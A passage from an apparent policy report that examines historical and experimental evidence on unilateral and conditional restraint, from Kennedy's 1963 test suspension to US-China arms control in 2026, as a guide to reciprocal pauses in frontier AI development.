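Senders may also overestimate how much their sacrifices impress others. In earlier games that Quek ran in 2016, players he assigned high resolve were more likely to send a costly signal, as theory predicts. But the other players were as likely to back down without the signal as with it. If governments behave similarly, Washington might regard a thirty-day wait as a serious sacrifice while Beijing barely takes it into account.

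In *Costly Commitment Signals*, Lang and colleagues found that costly signals of cooperation within groups brought more cooperative people together when participants chose whether to send them, but not when the experimenters assigned them. This implies that signalling reflects a willingness to cooperate but does not create it. By the same reasoning, a Chinese laboratory that slows down only because it is short of chips would not be showing a willingness to cooperate.

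Lang and colleagues also found that low-cost signals sorted people better than high-cost ones. This finding conflicts with signalling theory and is hard to reconcile with Quek's results, though the two studies used very different tasks. Together, they give little guidance on how large a first step should be.

A signal's effect also depends on who receives it. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun tested this in 2020 with two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Those who became more trusting after a costly Iranian signal tended to be the people who needed reassurance least. Skeptics discounted it, so the signal polarized opinion further. The finding suggests that if China matched American restraint, it might encourage officials in Washington who already favored a deal while leaving opponents as suspicious as before. In Bayesian terms, the two camps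 would disagree about how likely an insincere government was to make the same move.

Governments usually assess signals in committees, which may make their first impressions harder to change. In a large experiment on judging an adversary's resolve, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025, *Diplomacy by Committee*) found that groups started with higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less after receiving new information. In three earlier experiments, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*) found that groups were as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation, the habit of thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Lindskold and Collins had found that groups responded well to GRIT, but their groups were playing a short game with an opponent they had no history with, unlike American and Chinese committees, which have decades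 of history to interpret.

### Experiments with Chinese participants

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. The security dilemma arises when a country takes defensive steps without seeing that they look threatening to others. Both publics showed signs of this thinking, the Chinese more strongly. Asking respondents to take the other side's perspective changed their policy preferences, but often toward escalation. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on how Americans understand China, likewise warns that taking a rival's perspective can amplify conflict. Osgood expected conciliatory acts to weaken hostile images, and these results suggest that appeals to empathy are a poor substitute for such acts.

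The closest test of reciprocal steps between the United States and China concerns tariffs. In *Deescalating a Trade War*, Quek and Yeung (2026) surveyed 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese citizens in April and May 2023. Respondents imagined a trade war in 2025 in which one country removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other country then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or did nothing. The table shows the percentage of respondents in each country who approved of how their own government handled the situation.

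| Response | Americans, US moves first | Chinese, US moves first | Americans, China moves first | Chinese, China moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 77 | 79 | 67 | 76 |
| $100 billion | 79 | 77 | 72 | 76 |
| $50 billion | 63 | 84 | 69 | 67 |
| Nothing | 60 | 70 | 45 | 63 |

The results are fairly encouraging for an American president who wants to move first, since 60% of American respondents approved of their government's handling of the matter even when China did nothing. But a half-sized Chinese response raised approval only to 63%, which was not a statistically significant difference. In China, the half-sized response was the most popular, with 84% approval, although its lead over an equal one could be chance. So Beijing might make a partial response that its own public liked but Americans treated as a snub. Osgood's invitation to reciprocate "in some form" could run into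 this problem, especially in AI, where there is no agreed way to compare a Chinese concession with an American one.

Chinese public opinion would put little pressure on Beijing to respond. When the United States moved first, 70% of Chinese respondents approved of their government doing nothing, and approval of an equal response was not statistically different. Communist Party members strongly supported whatever the government did. If China matched an American move, it would therefore more likely be the leadership's own decision than a concession to the public, but the leadership could also refuse without much fear of a public backlash.

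A few respondents explained their disapproval in writing. One Chinese participant thought the United States should cut tariffs first and China should "make its next move by gauging the U.S.'s sincerity". This is only one comment, but it illustrates how each side may regard the first step as a test for the other.

Tariffs are also an easier subject than frontier AI, because both economies benefit when tariffs fall and importers can see at the border whether a government has kept its promise. A secret training run offers neither that shared benefit nor that visibility. The sample included party members, but ordinary members do not set policy. These surveys therefore measure the political climate in which Chinese leaders would decide, and provide no direct evidence of how those leaders read American signals.

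### From the laboratory to governments

Experiments on students and ordinary citizens may tell us more about leaders than critics often suppose. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) reported a survey experiment in which two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands, affected the assessments of members of Israel's parliament, as they did the public's. How credible a member found a signal depended more on general attitudes to foreign policy than on military or political experience. New officials in Washington or Beijing could therefore interpret the same step differently from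 their predecessors.

Time and stakes are harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Lindskold's GRIT player had ten rounds in a short session to win someone over. Ten AI waiting periods of thirty days would take at least ten months, and a new model, an election or a crisis over Taiwan could intervene in that time. Participants in a prisoner's dilemma also risk little by giving a conciliatory opponent another chance. Even so, many of Yoder and Haynes's players defected against their own interest, and leaders who believed national survival was at stake might be even more cautious.

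The experiments are least informative about cheating. In the GRIT studies, an opponent could retaliate because it learned each player's choice, and a false announcement became obvious in the same round. A government that conceals a training run, however, can appear to reciprocate for months. Lindskold's results support announcing steps truthfully, keeping to them and retaliating when someone exploits them, but retaliation requires discovering the exploitation.

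The players also did not have to persuade an army, a legislature or competing companies to carry out their choices. An American president might announce a wait that a company then evaded, or Chinese officials might want to reciprocate but spend the whole thirty days deciding which ministry was responsible. The other side would see a broken promise or a refusal, though neither would reveal what the leaders intended.

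## Unilateral and conditional restraint in the Cold War and in climate policy

A year after Osgood published his strategy, President Kennedy tried something close to it. Governments have since taken other unilateral first steps and made conditional offers on nuclear weapons, troops and greenhouse gases. For each case, we can ask what a government offered and on what condition, what it gave up or risked, how the other side responded, and what anyone could learn from the response.

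### Kennedy's test suspension in 1963

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban treaty. The United States gave up little by suspending the tests, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, underground tests continued, and Kennedy could resume atmospheric testing if Moscow did.

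Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. In July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a test ban that left out underground tests, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed one in August. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also lists reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, in front-line troops in Central Europe and in the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in weapons.

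The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this exchange "The Kennedy Experiment" in a 1967 article. He argued that the Soviets matched the American steps roughly in proportion, at least in the short run. Most of the steps were symbolic, and neither side gave up anything it might need later. Etzioni thought the exchange stalled that autumn because it had succeeded too well. Public hopes were rising fast, West Germany objected, and the administration wanted no further concessions just before an election year. The Belfer Center notes that Etzioni missed initiatives that continued under President Johnson.

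But the speech may not have caused the thaw. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Moscow's open quarrel with China gave it another reason to want calm with Washington. The idea behind the treaty also predated the speech. Goodby, in a history of American arms control, recounts that Western leaders had sometimes suggested stopping atmospheric tests while negotiators worked out how to verify a ban on underground ones. Moscow had resisted an exemption for underground tests partly because it thought the Americans and British would be better at them. In August 1962 it rejected an Anglo-American draft much like the treaty it signed a year later. Its position changed during those twelve months, and Kennedy's speech came near the end of them.

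Skeptics doubted that the treaty restrained anyone. The New York Review of Books called it the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion". Both sides could keep developing weapons through underground tests, so an insincere Soviet government could have signed almost as easily as a sincere one. The episode is better evidence that a small step can get negotiations moving than that it can reveal intentions.

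### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

In July 1985, four months after taking power, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until January 1, or indefinitely if the United States joined. Gorbachev combined a unilateral initiative with a conditional pledge, since he stopped first but tied the length of the halt to the American response.

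Washington refused. Time's *East-West* reported that one reason Secretary of State George Shultz gave was that the Soviets had done this before and then abruptly begun "the largest nuclear-testing program ever undertaken". He was referring to a moratorium that CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of great power nuclear cooperation, classes as a partial success that then failed. Moscow stopped testing in March 1958 and called on the United States and Britain to follow. By November all three had stopped. In 1961 the Soviets resumed with a series of huge explosions that must have taken months to prepare. Shultz's account left out that President Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume from the end of 1959.

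The Reagan administration dismissed Gorbachev's moratorium as propaganda, and Time called the halt "rather self-serving". In December 1985 Gorbachev improved the offer, writing to Reagan that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if the United States stopped testing too. Moscow had refused for 25 years to let foreigners into its most sensitive military sites, and according to Time the administration now began to listen. In 1986 the Soviets also let a private group of American scientists set up seismometers near their main test site.

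The United States kept testing anyway. When Gorbachev extended the halt again in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). Two days after the announcement, analysts at FBIS (1986), the U.S. government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev was mainly trying to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and America. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after almost nineteen months without a test.

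The FBIS analysts were assessing Gorbachev's motives, but the State Department objected to a moratorium as such, and would have done so even if it had been certain that Gorbachev was sincere. So the American refusal revealed little about what Washington thought of him, and even less about how much American leaders feared nuclear war.

A Soviet analyst who concluded from the American response to Gorbachev's 1986 disarmament proposal that Reagan was unconcerned about nuclear weapons would have been wrong. In January of that year, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. When accused of propaganda, the Soviets asked why the Americans did not "test his intentions by accepting our proposal", according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could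 turn it down". Yet Moscow received no positive response to the package. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes a treaty on intermediate-range missiles as all that the Soviets could salvage from it.

Later evidence supports Gorbachev's sincerity. In internal papers for his October 1986 summit with Reagan, which appear in the Hoover Institution's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, Soviet officials put a nuclear test ban first and suggested a bilateral moratorium, so they were planning in private for what Gorbachev asked for in public. The National Security Archive (2019) found in declassified records that during the 1987 missile talks, most proposals for more intrusive inspections and deeper cuts came from the Soviet side. Under the resulting treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

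Even so, none of this shows what Gorbachev's government would have done if nobody had been able to check. Seismometers can detect all but small underground explosions, so it had little chance to cheat on a large scale. While the Soviet Union kept the promises that others could check, it ran a secret biological weapons programme throughout these years, in breach of a 1972 treaty that had no inspections. A secret AI training run would probably be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion but easier than a biological weapons laboratory.

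### The troop cuts of December 1988

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. He attached no conditions. Moscow would give up part of its advantage in conventional forces, including units suited to a surprise attack, and Western satellites could watch the tanks leave. A government planning to attack would have wanted to keep those units, so the cuts were a better signal than the test halt. The signal was still imperfect, because the Soviet economy needed the savings whatever Gorbachev intended.

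American officials welcomed the announcement but were slow to reciprocate. President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and spent months reviewing policy toward Moscow. In late May he proposed an equal ceiling of 275,000 on American and Soviet troops in Europe, and a wider treaty on conventional forces followed in November 1990.

Bush took almost six months to give a friendly reply to a large, visible and unconditional step, and he proposed negotiations instead of making a matching cut. The thirty-day AI waiting period described earlier would lapse after three months, and by that deadline Bush would have counted as refusing.

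### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

Bush moved first in September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, announcing that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and stand its bombers down from alert. Koch calls this design "unilateral-reciprocal" in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. The United States would act on its own but challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps.

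Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar measures. Bush added more in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, responded the next day. The American nuclear stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, and Koch writes that no other reduction was so large in so short a time.

Small groups made the decisions on both sides. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, report that Bush's aides excluded the State Department until the last moment, and that a few defence and foreign ministry officials worked out the Soviet position. Fuhrmann and Early, in *Following START*, tested several explanations for the American decision and concluded that Bush's willingness to take risks mattered most. A president can take a unilateral step without the years of bargaining that a treaty requires, but another president might never take it.

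The speed of the Soviet reply is weak evidence of Soviet sincerity. According to Sokov and Potter, Moscow's reasons for accepting closely resembled Washington's. Both governments worried about who would control thousands of small, scattered nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. A hostile Soviet leadership would have had the same worry and might have made the same cuts. Gorbachev had also wanted many of these cuts for years, and the National Security Archive (2016) shows that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made earlier.

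The United States would have given up little if Gorbachev had ignored Bush's step, because many of the weapons no longer had a purpose once Soviet forces began leaving Eastern Europe. Civilian officials at the Pentagon also hedged by insisting on keeping a large share of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and the government did not decide to retire them until 2010. The initiatives included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its part.

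### The Western terms that Moscow accepted in 1955

The closest the Cold War came to one side accepting the other's conditional pledge was in 1955. American, British and French negotiators at the United Nations had spent years proposing large cuts in conventional forces, followed by a ban on nuclear weapons, with international inspectors to check both. They could safely propose this as long as Moscow refused. On May 10, the Soviet Union proposed a plan that accepted most of the Western terms, including the troop ceilings.

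The United States then backed away from its earlier positions. At a summit in Geneva in July, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviets rejected it. Meanwhile, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, was planning to give earlier American positions "inactive status". In a letter to Stassen in the State Department's published records, a colleague wrote that it was unclear how this would affect the positions of Britain, France and Canada, which had made the proposals jointly with the United States. In September Stassen announced that the United States was placing a reservation on all its previous proposals. Henry Cabot Lodge, in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, later urged that Stassen have authority to lift the reservation, particularly for the proposed cuts in conventional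 forces.

In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) used declassified documents to explain the reversal and concluded that the American government did not want an agreement at the time. In game theory terms, the situation was Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because at least one side preferred an arms race to mutual restraint. No offer or reassurance can produce cooperation in Deadlock unless someone changes the payoffs, for example by adding trade or another issue to the bargain.

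Washington had some honest reasons to hesitate. The Soviets admitted in their plan that inspectors could not be sure of finding hidden nuclear weapons, and the inspection posts they proposed at ports, railway junctions and airfields would not have solved this problem. But the problem already existed when the West made its proposals, so if it justified rejecting the deal in September, the West also had good reason not to offer it.

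Moscow therefore learned more by accepting than Washington had learned from years of Soviet refusals. This should worry anyone who wants to use a conditional AI pledge as a test. A president who expects Beijing to refuse may not have asked the Pentagon or the AI companies whether they could accept the restraint if Beijing agreed. The danger is smaller when the proposer has already written the order or law that would carry out the promise, because opponents then have to object before the offer is made.

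### The European Union's 30% offer

In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union committed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries would commit to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries would "contribute adequately" according to their responsibilities and capabilities (quoted in EUbusiness). The Climate Policy Info Hub describes the targets as a way to stimulate United Nations negotiations on the period after 2012.

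The EU could have afforded to raise its emissions cut from 20% to 30%. A document published by the Norwegian government put the extra cost at about €33 billion in 2020, or 0.2% of the EU's GDP, before counting benefits such as cleaner air. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, no other major industrial power responded with a comparable promise. In May 2010 the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) set out the costs and benefits of the higher target, but the Commission did not propose adopting it, saying that others had not met the conditions.

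The vague terms of the EU's offer complicated its refusal. Nobody had defined "comparable" or "adequately", or said who would decide whether a country's promise qualified, so other governments could not know what would trigger the extra ten points. Some, including Australia and Norway, had also tied their more ambitious targets to what others did, so several countries were waiting for each other.

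It is also unclear whether the EU would have honored the offer willingly. TerraDaily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts* reported that the French and German industry and economy ministers insisted in 2010 on keeping the condition. Bellona, an environmental group, reported that Germany, Poland and Italy led the opposition to a 30% target, while Britain supported it. Because of the condition, governments could sign the same text whether or not they wanted the deeper cut. An American pledge could be popular in Washington for the same reason, because supporters of pacing could hope that China accepts while opponents count on it to refuse.

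The EU's emissions in 2020 were about 31% below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. That was roughly the cut it had offered, although no one had met its terms. Its restraint had depended more on gas prices, the growth of renewable energy and the state of the economy than on other countries' promises.

Conditional offers are easier to make in climate policy than in an arms race. A country that cuts emissions alone bears an economic cost but does not become vulnerable to attack, and national emissions are hard to hide for long. If a conditional climate pledge still failed, vague terms are a likely cause, and AI negotiators would find "comparable" restraint harder to define than climate negotiators do.

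### Counting how states answer each other

A few famous cases can't show how governments usually respond. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) looked for regular patterns in relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They used events data, in which researchers score each public act of one state toward another reported in the news by how cooperative or hostile it is. Adding up the scores gives a running measure of, for example, American behaviour toward China. They then used vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the other two. This lets researchers estimate how the others respond to one country's unexpected friendly move.

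They found that all three countries tended to answer cooperation with cooperation. None became more cooperative after hostile treatment, according to *Reciprocity in International Studies*, a review of the field by Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010). All three also showed strong policy inertia, mostly continuing what they had been doing. The United States reciprocated more than the Soviet Union overall, but over the four decades its responses became less consistent while Soviet responses became more consistent. Relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

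Goldstein and Freeman also used their model to compare strategies. A version of GRIT in which the initiator steadily increased its cooperation did best. One in which the initiator took unilateral steps at a fixed level improved relations only while the steps continued. The simulations are based on past behaviour and leave out the progress an initiator might lose while it waits.

Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward, however, examined the same three countries and found no short-term reciprocity. Each country's behaviour depended mostly on its own past conduct, and relations drifted back toward their usual level after a crisis or a friendly gesture. If they are right, a single thirty-day step would probably have no lasting effect on US-China relations.

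In a later study, published in 1995, Goldstein found "weak reciprocal responses and strong inertia" between Washington and Beijing, meaning that each returned less than it received. He also showed mathematically that such partial responses can sustain cooperation nearly as well as full ones if both governments care enough about the future. So if China answered a thirty-day wait with something smaller, this might be its normal behaviour and not a sign of bad faith. China and the Soviet Union also cut troops along their shared border in the 1980s without a formal bargain. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Sino-Soviet Relations and U.S. Policy* describes most of these cuts as unilateral, apparently made on a tacit assumption that the other side would reciprocate.

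Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, used 504 months of events data to ask what changed Soviet behaviour toward the United States. Soviet conduct became markedly more cooperative when Gorbachev took power, the only change of Soviet leader with a lasting effect. His unilateral initiatives had no detectable effect beyond that. The study measured how the Soviet Union treated the United States, not how Washington responded to the initiatives, so it is not evidence that GRIT failed. The results suggest that the initiatives reflected a new leader's aims, which would make them informative about intentions even if they did little to change the relationship on their own.

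The same study does not settle whether American pressure led Gorbachev to negotiate. Soviet behaviour tracked American behaviour more closely under Reagan than in the 1970s, but Schneider and colleagues could not show that one caused the other. They also found no sharp turn in American policy when Reagan took office, because relations had already worsened under President Carter.

A deeper limit of events data is that they don't measure sincerity. Coders give a concession the same score whether or not the government means to keep it. They also work from public reports, so they miss secret cheating and quiet restraint.

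### Selection, hindsight and misread signals

Historians write about famous leaders' first steps that produced results. Small gestures that the other side ignored are less well recorded, so the published cases probably make unilateral initiatives look more successful than they are. Leaders also choose moments when the other side is likely to respond. Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced them, and Bush acted in 1991 when the Soviet leadership badly wanted help and stability. An American president who took a first step on AI without private signs of Chinese interest would have worse odds than Kennedy or Bush had.

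We now know that Gorbachev later accepted inspections and allowed Eastern Europe to leave Soviet control, but officials in August 1985 knew only that a new Soviet leader had announced a halt to nuclear testing much like one that had ended badly. Suppose they put the chance that he was sincere at 20%, and thought that a sincere leader would announce such a halt 60% of the time and an insincere one 40% of the time. The announcement should then have raised their estimate only to 27%, so their skepticism that summer was reasonable.

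The offer to admit inspectors should have changed more minds. If a sincere leader would have made it half the time and an insincere one only a tenth of the time, the estimated probability that the leader was sincere would have risen from 27% to 65%. These numbers are invented, but the Soviet refusals of the previous 25 years suggest that insincere leaders rarely made such offers. Officials who still treated the moratorium as a stunt in 1986 mistook a sincere step for an insincere one, which is a false negative.

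Restraint can also produce false positives. The moratorium that began in 1958 held for nearly three years, and an observer in 1960 might have seen it as growing proof of Soviet good faith. Mutual suspicion can also undermine restraint that both sides think they are practising. The cooperation theorists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane attributed the collapse of US-Soviet détente in the 1970s partly to each side's belief that the other was exploiting its restraint.

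Washington eventually found a way to test Soviet openness without either country having to stop nuclear testing. In 1988 American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. In the AI equivalent, each side would let the other's experts try out monitoring equipment at one of its data centres before either accepted a limit on training. This would show whether Beijing was willing to allow outside monitoring, but would reveal little about whether it would honor a limit.

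## How China has answered American arms control offers

China took no part in the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear forces, and since 2019 it has turned down repeated American invitations to negotiate new ones. It also declined to join an American ban on one kind of anti-satellite test. But in 2024, after more than a year of negotiation, it agreed to a joint statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These cases resemble an AI offer more closely than the Soviet cases do because they involve the same two governments, with China as the weaker side.

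### The invitations of 2019 and 2020

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and was due to expire in February 2021. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, objected that it left China free to "build up to an unlimited level", according to the Arms Control Association's *China’s Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*. In May 2019 Trump said that he had already spoken to the Chinese and that they very much wanted to join a three-way deal. The Chinese Foreign Ministry soon said that China would not take part.

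The United States kept asking China to join arms control talks. At talks with Russia in Vienna in June 2020, the American envoy posted a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them. The Trump administration did not publish a figure for the limit it wanted China to accept.

Fu Cong, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, replied on July 8 that China would "be happy to participate the next day" if the Americans were ready to come down to China's level, but that this was not going to happen (Associated Press (2020)). China Daily (2020) reported that he also called the invitation a ploy to give Washington a pretext for leaving New START. A day later the Trump administration said it welcomed China's apparent openness to talks, according to The Washington Times (2020).

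Fu's reply had the form of a conditional pledge. He named what the United States had to do and promised that China would then take part. But China had about 320 warheads at the time, and the United States and Russia had at least 5,000 each. CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* (2020) calculated that Washington would have had to eliminate more than 4,500 warheads to meet the condition. Any American president, even one who wanted arms control, would have refused, so Beijing could learn nothing from the refusal.

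The American invitation was a poor test for a similar reason. Even a Chinese government that wanted arms control would have hesitated to enter talks that might fix its arsenal at a sixteenth of its rivals'. Suppose Washington thought there was a 30% chance that Beijing was sincere, and that a sincere government would refuse 90% of the time and an insincere one 95%. The refusal should then have lowered Washington's estimate only to 29%.

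### From the end of New START to the Shenzhen summit

President Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START for five years in 2021. Trump let it expire on February 5, 2026, and turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said true arms control was impossible without China. Washington had in effect made its restraint conditional on Beijing's. Beijing refused, and the last limits on American and Russian long-range weapons lapsed.

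Fu had predicted something like this in 2020. That doesn't prove the invitation was a ploy, since American officials had real reasons to worry about China's buildup. But Chinese officials have seen Washington cite China's absence as a reason to drop an existing limit, and they may see the claim that American AI companies cannot slow down unless China does as the same argument.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). The American stockpile is therefore about eight times the size of China's, down from at least sixteen times in 2020. SIPRI also estimates that China has added about 100 warheads a year since 2023 (Prothom Alo's *China rejected calls to enter nuclear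 talks after US-Russia treaty lapses*).

In February, the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said China might achieve nuclear parity in four or five years (Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). In November, Trump said, "They'll catch us within 10 years" (Associated Press' *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026)). If China adds 100 warheads a year, it would need about 44 years to match the present American total, but only about nine to reach the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed. How far behind China is depends on which warheads one counts, and AI negotiators will face similar arguments.

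Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of exploiting "legally-binding US-Russian restraint" to expand its arsenal (Arab News' *US says new nuclear deal should include China*). His accusation resembles the fear that China would use an American AI slowdown to catch up. China's stockpile did nearly double in six years while the US-Russian treaty limited American forces, though China might have built the weapons anyway. The United States could safely wait because it started so far ahead in nuclear weapons, but if its lead in AI is only a few months, it could lose that lead in a few months.

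China's public answer hardly changed during 2026. In February, Ambassador Shen Jian said that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States or Russia. He also urged the United States to accept Russia's offer to keep the treaty's limits, as Fortune (2026) reported. On October 16, after Trump again claimed to be discussing denuclearisation with China and Russia, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that asking China to join such talks now was unfair, unreasonable and impossible (Sputnik, *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应*, 2026).

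On the same day another Chinese ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make drastic cuts, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). SIPRI counts Russia's arsenal as the largest, but Li plainly meant the United States, because he went on to criticise its stated ambitions for its nuclear deterrent. A government concerned only with the size of the larger arsenals would have addressed Russia too.

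Chinese officials were more willing to talk in private. During the year they met American officials on the sidelines of international gatherings to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing, which China denies. On November 19, Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, and the three governments promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", in the words of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

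The promise commits China to very little. It contains no timetable or limits, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Still, Beijing agreed to discuss nuclear risks with the United States and Russia a month after calling disarmament talks with them impossible.

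Two details suggest that China's position may have shifted further. Xi again called for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons but did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. He may have left it out only to be polite as host, since Li had made the demand a month before. Trump also told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States would cut 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

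If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing has softened its terms a great deal. Fu wanted the United States to come down to China's level, but after a cut of 2,000 warheads the United States would still have about five times as many as China. However, the account is Trump's paraphrase, and the declaration mentions no such offer. Washington could learn more by asking China at what number it would stop and how others could check.

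### The ban on destructive anti-satellite tests

In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and hit their target. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites and scattered more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. Harris attached no conditions and invited other countries to make the same promise. The pledge resembled the unilateral initiatives Osgood recommended. It was public, anyone with good radar could check compliance, and the United States gave up little, because it had last destroyed a satellite in 2008.

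More than thirty countries made the same promise, and in December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make it. China and Russia voted against. Chinese diplomats objected that the ban covered only one kind of test and left the United States free to develop, deploy and use anti-satellite weapons. They preferred a treaty that China and Russia had proposed in 2008 to ban weapons in space.

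The number of countries that joined makes the initiative look more successful than it was. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and of those four only the United States has made the promise. Most of the countries that joined gave up something they had never been able to do. China's refusal was therefore normal among countries that had this ability, and is weak evidence that China is unusually hostile to restraint.

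China has also conducted no known destructive anti-satellite test since 2007, when it destroyed an old weather satellite and created more than 3,000 pieces of debris. It had apparently refrained from such tests for fifteen years before the American announcement, though it would not promise to do so. Beijing could likewise hold back an AI training run without ever accepting an American offer. Washington would then find it hard to tell whether its own restraint had made any difference, since in space China's restraint began long before America's.

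### The Lima statement

The United States said in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that it would always keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. On November 16, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

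Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. He says this was because Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

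Sullivan does not explain what persuaded Beijing, but several things had changed. Biden and Xi had eased tensions at a summit in California in November 2023, and their officials had held a first meeting on AI risks in Geneva the following May. The form of the request may also have mattered. If China had copied the American, British and French commitment, it would have looked like a latecomer to a Western position, but in Lima Xi issued the statement with Biden as an equal. Biden had only two months left in office, so waiting would have meant starting again with Trump.

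China entered the agreement even though it had suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing could evidently separate arms control from the Taiwan dispute when it wanted to.

The statement was a weak test of sincerity. It came with no inspections, and China gave up nothing it was likely to want, because few governments would choose to let a machine start a nuclear war. If a sincere government would have signed 90% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time, the signature should have raised a 30% estimate that China was sincere to only about 33%. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, ranks Lima above anything Washington and Beijing had achieved together on other common problems since about 2009. That is too generous, since Barack Obama and Xi announced national climate targets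 together in 2014. But Lima showed that Beijing may eventually accept an American proposal it has long resisted.

### Why China refuses

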